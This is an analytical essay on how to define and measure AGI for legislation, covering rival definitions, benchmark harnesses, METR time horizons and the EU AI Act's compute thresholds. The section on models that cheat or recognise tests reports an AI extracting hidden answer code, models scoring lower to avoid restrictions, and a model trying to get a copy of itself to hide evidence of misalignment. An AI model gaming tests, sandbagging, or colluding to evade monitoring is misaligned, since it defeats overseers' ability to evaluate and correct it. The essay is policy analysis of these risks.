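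*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further problems. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter had answered that switching between reasonable languages adds only a small, fixed number of bits. But even ten extra bits would cut an environment's weight to about a thousandth, so the choice of language could still change which of two agents scores higher.

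The formula captures one important part of what could make an AI dangerous, since an agent that can achieve many goals in unfamiliar situations would be hard to contain if it had the wrong goals. But it would give a low score to a dangerous specialist, as it does to Deep Blue, because its abilities are narrow.

### Doing economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans ...". To apply this definition, a regulator would have to decide whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, and whether the workers may use AI tools themselves, and then compare AI systems with workers across the economy. It is also unclear whether cost counts, so a system that writes slightly worse contracts than a lawyer for a hundredth of the price might or might not "outperform" the lawyer.

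Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object to defining AGI by economic value because some kinds of intelligence have no clear price. They add that a system creates economic value only once people use it, and that legal or ethical concerns may keep it from doing work it is capable of. Their second point matters more for safety. Changes in jobs and wages would show that a system is AGI only after its release, which is too late for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe. A regulator could avoid this by testing what work a system can do, but would then need a test for each important occupation.

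OpenAI has not kept to one definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser "generally smarter than humans". Leaked documents reportedly show a third definition, in its contract with Microsoft, under which the technology would have to bring in $100 billion to count as AGI. A company could reach that figure by selling a modest product to enough people. In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new statement of principles put less emphasis on AGI. A law that borrowed OpenAI's definition would now depend on a phrase the company has partly set aside.

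The economic definition suits a policy on unemployment but is less suited to one on extinction, because a system that could do only one job, AI research, might start the runaway self-improvement that Barrett and Baum described.

### Performance and breadth in levels

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replaced the single finishing line with a grid. One side of the grid is generality. A narrow system handles a clearly limited task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other side is performance:

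| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI". They thought most older definitions best matched "Competent AGI", while the definition in OpenAI's charter was closer to "Exceptional AGI".

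The grid is clearer than the charter about which humans to compare a system with, but it doesn't include a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues declined to set the share of tasks a system must pass, saying only that it would be very high and probably below 100%. They also left open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory, and whether the humans may use tools. They suggested that whether tools are allowed may depend on the task. A fair test of a self-driving car, for example, might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

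A short list of tasks is not an adequate definition of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one definition that requires success at three of five tasks proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, including understanding a film, writing a long program without bugs and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A developer could train a system for any three of the five without making it general.

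The split between narrow and general is also crude, since a system that can do half of all office tasks fits neither description. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead proposes five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these depend on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters.

Morris and colleagues connect their levels to danger. They expect most of the risk below "Expert" to come from what people do with AI, mass job losses to become likely at "Expert", and many of the extreme risks to emerge at the top two levels. They note that these predictions about typical systems could fail because the order in which a system acquires its skills matters. A system that masters chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics might be dangerous at a low overall level, and a rating for performance on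 most tasks would not reveal this.

### Learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for, rather than how well it performs. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) describes an AGI, in his view, as a system that can do this at least as well as a human. Two students might get the same mark in an exam, one after a week of study and the other after ten years. Their performance is equal, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

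A regulator would have to set unfamiliar tasks and record how much practice the system needed. This requires knowing what was in the system's training data, which may include tasks that the examiner thinks are new. The choice of tasks is again open to dispute. ARC-AGI uses abstract puzzles that people find easy, and critics reply that a system might be bad at them and still have general intelligence.

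Efficient learning matters to safety in a way the other definitions tend to miss, because a fast learner could pick up a harmful skill after its safety tests were over. But an AI that learned to attack hospital computers from an enormous amount of data can do the same damage as one that learned from three examples.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to equal or surpass "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this standard into ten domains using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.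 Each domain is worth 10% of the score, and only a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

This is much easier to observe than success in most of the economy, because the paper specifies tasks for each domain and anyone can check by hand whether a system does them. The paper explicitly excludes physical skills, specialised professional know-how and the combined expertise of many people.

Equal weighting is a choice, however, because psychologists' tests do not determine how much each ability should count. It gives auditory processing, which includes keeping a musical beat, as much weight as reasoning. Burnell and colleagues also draw on psychology but use a different list of ten faculties, which includes social cognition, attention and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They measure speed separately. They compare the AI with a representative sample of adults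 who have at least finished secondary school and who work with the same tools as the AI. A regulator who wants a definition from psychology therefore still has to choose which list to use, and whether to compare AI with a well-educated adult or a broader sample of the population.

Neither list was designed to detect danger. Burnell and colleagues say that a system's tendencies, including its willingness to take risks and how well its values match people's, are outside their profile and need separate tests. Hendrycks and colleagues also measure only what a system can do. A tone-deaf AI with full marks in everything else would not meet their definition of AGI, but being tone-deaf would not make it any safer.

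### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre doubts that "human level" has a definite meaning, because people differ enormously at any mental task and an AI's abilities need not rise together the way a person's often do. An AI will be far above humans at some tasks while still below them at others.

Aguirre, a physicist, uses several labels for AGI. The weakest kind performs tasks at about the average human level. "Full" AGI can do roughly all human intellectual work on its own, at or above the level of top experts, and can learn new skills efficiently. No human meets this standard. Aguirre asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of combined into one person who never tires and works for less than the minimum wage.

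He also reinterprets the letters A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means acting without much outside direction or oversight, generality means range of tasks, and intelligence means competence at mental tasks. Each comes in degrees. He thinks the danger, like much of the value, lies where all three are high, a combination that only humans had when he wrote.

Of the six approaches, this one is closest to the account of loss of control in which a capable system makes and carries out its own plans. A regulator would have to observe how long a system works without approval, how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them. The definition sets no threshold for any of the three. A company could also make a product appear less autonomous by having a person click "approve" every hour, whether or not that person understood what they were approving.

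### Why generality and danger come apart

A system can be dangerous without being general. An AI that could only find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them would be unable to draft a letter or plan a holiday, but someone could use it to shut down power stations. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) explains that, for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, even superintelligence does not have to be "general". His criterion is whether a system can match or beat humans at achieving ends, whatever mix of abilities it uses.

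A system can also be general without being autonomous. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, from people doing everything themselves to AI acting as a fully independent agent. Using a very capable system only to answer questions limits the danger, but perhaps not for long, since another user could connect the same model to a browser and a bank account and tell it to act on its own. Autonomy depends partly on the software and permissions around a model, so an inspector who examined only the model could miss it.

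Finally, a general and autonomous system could be aligned, so that it understands what people want and reliably does it. This would remove one route to catastrophe, but an obedient AI would also obey criminals. Aguirre imagines a crime syndicate using full AGI to hack, spy on and blackmail thousands of people at once.

"AGI" is therefore at best a proxy for danger, though it may still be a useful one. A general system has more ways around an obstacle than a narrow one, and its developers are less able to predict what it will do. But a rule that covers only general systems needs to be paired with another that covers dangerous narrow ones.

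### One system, different verdicts

The verdicts below come from applying each definition to an imaginary AI. This AI is better than any human at mathematics and coding and can work alone for days. At most other desk work, it is about as good as a typical professional. When a job ends, it forgets nearly everything it learned.

| Definition | Is it an AGI? | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
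| Legg and Hutter: goals across environments | No verdict | Nobody can compute the score, and there is no pass mark. |
| OpenAI's charter: economic work | Probably not | It only equals people at most work. The answer could change if lower cost counts as outperforming them. |
| Morris and colleagues: levels | Yes, "Competent AGI" | It matches skilled adults on most tasks. The answer could change if lasting learning were compulsory. |
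| Chollet: learning new skills | Unknown | The description does not say how much practice it needs to learn something unfamiliar. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: well-educated adult | No | It fails one of the ten domains, storing long-term memories. |
| Aguirre: "full" AGI | No | It falls short of top experts in most fields. |
| Aguirre: weakest kind of AGI | Yes | It performs at or above the average human level. |

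More testing would show whether the system meets Chollet's definition. It would not resolve the conflict between the two definitions the system clearly meets and the two it clearly does not, because that conflict is not about what the system can do.

The system might also change category quickly if its operator lets it save notes to a disk and read them before the next job, because it may then forget much less. Whether this counts as memory depends on the rules about tools. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they note that a test of memory for historical events no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet. A developer who wanted to avoid a rule based on the well-educated adult could submit the model for testing without the ability to save notes, then add that ability to the version it sells.

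The system described also has much of what worries people who study loss of control. It could do AI research and break into computers, and it would work for days at a time without anyone watching each step. Yet mathematics counts for at most 10% of its score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and coding is not one of the ten domains. Its limited memory keeps it from qualifying as AGI but is a weak safeguard, because a few days may be long enough to do serious damage.

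### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

One explanation for these disagreements is that "AGI" is a contested concept in Gallie's sense, so no amount of evidence could end them. Calling a system generally intelligent both describes it and credits it with something valuable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points to two more of Gallie's features: the concept has many parts that people can weigh differently, and it is open to revision as new cases appear. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular whether people who disagree about the concept accept the same original example of it.

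The paper tests the idea on a common claim, that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as their standard, but they require AI to match that adult across the whole range of abilities, not just at many tasks. Someone who thinks paid work is what matters can call the full-range requirement irrelevant, while someone who cares about human-like understanding can call the list of tasks cherry-picked. More test results would not resolve their disagreement about which abilities should count.

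The usual reply is that laws often use contested terms. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that "the environment" and "energy" also have unclear boundaries, yet environmental and energy policy are still meaningful. This is right about the names of policy fields, but the rules within those fields also rely on more specific terms. A rule on river pollution will usually list substances and permitted amounts, so an inspector never has to decide what "the environment" is. Similarly, a law could use "AGI" in its title and statement of purpose while something more specific triggers the duties.

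The contested-concept argument is therefore a poor reason not to legislate, but it does show why legislators shouldn't wait for scientists to agree. It also shows that a statutory definition will favour some values over others, so it matters who sets and revises it. Even a precise term that everyone understands can fail to cover the whole danger. The Outer Space Treaty banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", which left a loophole for a Soviet system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

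### A checklist for writing a rule

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposes that a legal definition of AI should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others add that developers should be able to tell in advance whether a system will fall under the definition. These standards sometimes conflict, since a flexible definition is rarely the most precise one. Together with the problems above, they suggest eight questions for anyone drafting a rule on AGI.

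1. **Which harm is the rule meant to prevent?** A definition based on jobs may suit a rule on unemployment. A rule on loss of control should look at autonomy and at particular abilities, such as hacking and AI research.
2. **Can the developer apply it in time?** If a duty begins before training, the definition must refer to something the developer knows by then.
3. **Are the humans, tasks, tools and costs specified?** "Better than humans" leaves all four to the lawyers.
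4. **Does it cover the system people will actually use?** That includes its memory, its tools and its freedom to act without approval.
5. **Can one weakness exempt a dangerous system?** A requirement to match humans at everything gives developers a reason to leave one ability undeveloped.
6. **What happens to dangerous specialists?** If the definition requires generality, another rule has to cover them.
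7. **Which mistake is worse?** A prize for the first AGI should go only to a clear winner. A rule that requires extra safety tests can afford to include some harmless systems. A ban needs sharper edges, and Aguirre's chapter *How to Not Build AGI* (2025), which proposes one, asks for definitions "as crisp as possible" for whatever is prohibited.
8. **Can officials update it without rewriting the past?** Tests go out of date, so the definition needs numbered versions. A new version should apply to future systems, and a developer who passed under the old one should be able to see exactly what has changed.

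## Measuring whether a system meets the definition

To apply a rule that depends on a definition, somebody has to test a real system and announce the result. The "well-educated adult" definition is the easiest to turn into a number, because Hendrycks and colleagues published scores with it. They assessed OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) in each of their ten domains. A score of 1 means the model can do everything they expect of a well-educated adult in that domain.

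| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Reading and writing | 0.6 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 0.4 | 1 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 0.7 |
| Working memory | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 0.4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 0.6 |
| Speed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | **0.27** | **0.57** |

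GPT-5's scores add up to 5.7, and dividing by ten gives an "AGI score" of 57%. Both models are old now, but in August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still listed only these two. A current model would presumably score higher, but the arithmetic would have the same problems.

One problem is again whether saved notes count as memory. If they did, GPT-5 might get full marks for storing memories, which would raise its total to 67%. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would probably count them, since he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that whether a system keeps its memories inside the model or on a scratchpad is a detail. Hendrycks and colleagues also specify tasks rather than a fixed exam, so assessors have to choose their own questions, and two honest assessors could give the same model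 different scores.

### Strengths that hide weaknesses

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging scores at all, because an average lets strengths make up for failures. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics, for example, offset its inability to store memories. Fourati argues that mental abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, and that a system with no long-term memory is not general however well it does elsewhere.

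The proposed replacement is the generalised mean:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest scores count for more. The formula does not work when p is 0, so it is replaced by the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. For a system with two scores, 1 and 0.25, the average is 0.625, the geometric mean is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is 0.4.

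A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores were. Fourati avoids this by setting a floor of one millionth and raising any lower score to it. The geometric mean for GPT-5 is then:

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.15

With a floor of 0.01 instead, the result is 0.39. Both floors are practically zero as exam marks, but one result is more than twice the other.

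Fourati does not settle on one value of p, but averages M(p) over all values from −1 to 1. This combined score was 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, using an earlier version of the data in which GPT-5 averaged 58%. The scores in the table above give GPT-5 about 23%. This figure also depends on the floor:

| GPT-5's score | Floor of one millionth | Floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 57% | 57% |
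| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 15% | 39% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.001% | 9% |
| Fourati's combined score | 23% | 36% |

As evidence that the combined score is more realistic, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult puzzle test on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because percentages on different tests have no common unit and the comparison covers very few models.

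The choice of mean doesn't affect whether a system is an AGI under this definition, because a system scores 100% on any of the means only if it has full marks in every domain. The choice does matter if a legislator sets a lower threshold. For example, if extra safety checks begin at 80%, a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would be checked under the arithmetic mean, where it scores 90%, but not under the geometric mean with Fourati's floor, where it scores 25%. Fourati's objection is persuasive if the question is whether a system is general. But the geometric mean is less suitable for a safety rule, because it would exempt a dangerous system that has a single severe weakness.

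### The arrival claims of September 2026

Public claims that AGI has arrived have mostly come without any such calculation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes Brockman on AGI: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In the Stratechery interview, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

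Three days after Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts two earlier declarations by him. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. His September post did not mention that test, and nobody had shown that Astra could pass it. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

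Marcus's own standard is also open to question. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks and proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. One task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. Marcus also helped write the Hendrycks definition, and *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, accuses him of moving the goalposts from that definition to a list that partly describes superintelligence.

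Basil Halperin, an economist whom Roytburg interviewed, was sure that AGI had not arrived. He had asked an AI to move his old playlists to another music service, and it succeeded only after three hours of his supervision. But he had used GPT-5.6, an earlier model, so his experiment is weak evidence about Astra. Halperin would look for signs of AGI in real interest rates, which should rise by roughly one percentage point for each point of extra economic growth that investors expect. Rates had risen by three or four points since 2021, partly, he thought, because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. Interest rates reflect what investors expect of the whole economy, so an inspector could not use them to classify one model.

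A week after the release, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, including Turing's Imitation Game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Astra did well on many modern tests. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 72.6% on a test of computer use. But the Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Imitation Game, and nobody had tried Astra on some of the other tests.

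The Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. At about the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model had generated the proof, while Astra had formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore evidence of what the two systems could do together, but it is not evidence that Astra could have found the proof itself. An inspector classifying a single product would need to separate its contribution from those of other systems.

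### One puzzle test, two scores

The most quoted evidence that AGI had arrived was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. A player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people who tried the same games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses the same standard harness for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. With this harness, Astra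 scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, far above its best result with the standard harness.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game afresh after every move because the harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest messages. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI put the average human tester's score at 48%. The company gains from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirmed that the settings greatly affect them.

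ARC Prize now reports results with both the standard harness and OpenAI's settings. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI replies that its customers use the model with OpenAI's settings. Those settings are the better guide for a safety rule, because a system does harm in the form people use.

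Many readers saw news reports that misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage made this comparison. On the same harness, the score still rose remarkably, from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

The gap has not closed since. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2, released in November, at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The harness can also change which model ranks first. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, behind GPT-6.2, but Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives it 79% on the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

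ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. With OpenAI's harness, however, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, so it was not winning by brute force. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

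### How hard the testers try

The two harnesses illustrate a general weakness of capability tests. A test can show that a system is able to do something but not that it is unable to, because a system that fails might succeed with different tools, instructions or settings. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) notes that OpenAI calls its own evaluations "a lower bound".

If a law required a licence for any system that scored at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would each need one with OpenAI's harness but not with the standard harness. The developer could avoid the licence by choosing the weaker harness.

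Good testers work hard to bring out what a model can do. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the testers choose suitable software and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the main test six times per task and check that the model had enough computing budget to finish. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

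A rule could require similar effort by specifying the tools, memory settings and budget, and by letting outside testers look for a better set-up than the developer's. Someone may still find a better one after the release, so the result should expire when the product gains new tools or memory.

### Tasks too short for the model

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on more than two hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

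The curve has this form, where t is the human time and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b × log t)))

If a model completes 90% of tasks that take people one hour, 50% of four-hour tasks and 10% of sixteen-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work unsupervised. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

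If a model succeeds at nearly every task, testers cannot use this method to find the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR already described the larger collection as "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a plausible range from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR then warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

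A law covering systems with a time horizon of at least 40 hours, about a working week, would have been unenforceable with that test, because the early Mythos model might have been well below or well above the threshold. The law could instead cover any system unless the test shows it is below the threshold. Developers would then have a reason to pay for longer tasks, but some harmless systems would be covered only because nobody had finished building the test.

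*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, tested how much the results depend on METR's statistics, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The horizon's estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. METR's trend is therefore a much better basis for a forecast than a single model's horizon is for a legal threshold.

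Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legislator can't assume that each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step towards danger.

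The testers have responded mainly by building harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November, and the rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

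These tasks extend the range of the test, but while a computer can check whether a program works, only people can say whether an evaluation is useful. A company that failed such a test could dispute their opinion in court.

### Models that cheat or recognise the test

Some models cheat on evaluation tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude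 that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

The usual scoring makes sense for measuring honest software work, but it could mislead a safety regulator. Breaking into a test's hidden files is itself a relevant ability, and a system that does so against instructions is more worrying than one that simply fails. A law should require testers to report cheating separately, so that a low score doesn't hide it.

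It is harder to detect when a model recognises a test, because the model may leave no sign of unusual behaviour. METR noticed Sol reasoning about its test environment. Bengio and colleagues had described models that scored lower when a high score would have restricted their deployment. A model that recognises a test could also behave better than usual, which would make its tendencies look safer than they are.

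Suppose a model breaks its operator's rules in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests as tests and follows the rules in all of those. Testers will see it break the rules in only 1% of tests (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01). Running ten times as many tests will make that estimate more precise, but won't bring it closer to 5%. If the next version recognises 98% of tests, the observed rate will fall to 0.1%, and the developer could report a tenfold improvement although the model behaves no better in real use.

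METR drew a similar conclusion about Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model's misconduct was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. It would be more concerned if later models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, Sol attempted to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

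A rule that exempted any model with a clean test result would be dangerous under these conditions. A system's bad behaviour in a test should count much more heavily than its good behaviour. Testers try to compensate for the weak evidence from good behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's. This works only while the reasoning is honest. METR praised OpenAI for not training the model against its written reasoning, partly because penalising bad thoughts may teach a model to stop writing them down. Developers can also monitor their models in real work, where there is no test to recognise. METR says that outsiders cannot verify from an ordinary test before release whether a model is merely getting better at evading such monitoring. They would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

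### Laboratories that disagree

Two laboratories can also test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China reported that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. Bello cites the two results as a sign of how hard it is to establish what a model can do.

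Self-replication needs as much definition as AGI, although it sounds like something that either happens or doesn't. One tester might count a working copy on the same computer, while a stricter one might require the model to obtain an outside server, copy itself there and survive an attempt to delete it. The result also depends on the tools and instructions the model is given, so two laboratories can disagree without either having made a mistake.

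If a rule accepts a pass from any approved laboratory, developers can try several until one passes their system. Suppose each laboratory has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their errors are independent. A developer who tries three has a 49% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8³). If the rule instead applies when any of the three detects the ability, the chance of missing it falls to 0.8% (0.2³). But if each laboratory also has a 10% chance of a false alarm, a harmless system has a 27% chance of triggering the rule (1 − 0.9³).

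That may be acceptable if the rule only requires further tests, but not if it imposes a ban. In either case, the rule should require developers to disclose every test they commission.

Testers can reduce such disagreements by publishing their methods. ARC Prize labels each score with the harness used and publishes its testing software. METR publishes its analysis code and data, which lets outsiders check its calculations. A government could go further and give all approved laboratories the same test, with the same definition of success. The laboratories would then disagree less often, but their errors would no longer be independent. If the shared test failed to detect a dangerous ability, all of them could miss it.

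## Setting a legal trigger

In the European Union, South Korea and California, the strictest duties on AI developers apply above a certain amount of training compute, whether or not the system is an AGI. Legislators can therefore set this trigger even if laboratories continue to disagree about what models can do. The drawback is that the rule can cover a system that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

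### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act regulates most AI by its use, but it has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks. This definition covers models far less capable than AGI. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model with about a billion parameters (the values it learns in training) can reach that figure.

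The duties most relevant to catastrophe apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which are presumed once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

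When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers the seven criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024): the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results (including autonomy and access to tools), market reach and the number of users. Only market reach has a numerical threshold. The Commission presumes a high impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Officials can use this discretion to designate a capable model that was cheap to train, but not a dangerous specialised one, because the rules cover only general-purpose models.

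The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) says it expects this level to change over time. The standard therefore always covers the most advanced models, but it has little to do with danger. If the most advanced models of some year were harmless, they would still qualify. A new model as capable as an older, dangerous one might not qualify if more capable models had since been released, and its developer could contest the presumption on those grounds.

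*Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model will pass the threshold. Companies plan their computing well in advance, so the guidelines call for them to estimate it before the main training run begins. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof and must follow the rules in the meantime. It cannot base its case on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses a risk the developer must keep managing.

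The Act itself contains little about loss of control. Recital 110, part of its explanatory preamble, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city", field of activity or community, which is far short of extinction. But Stix and colleagues note that the code of practice, which developers may follow to demonstrate compliance, explicitly lists loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess and mitigate.

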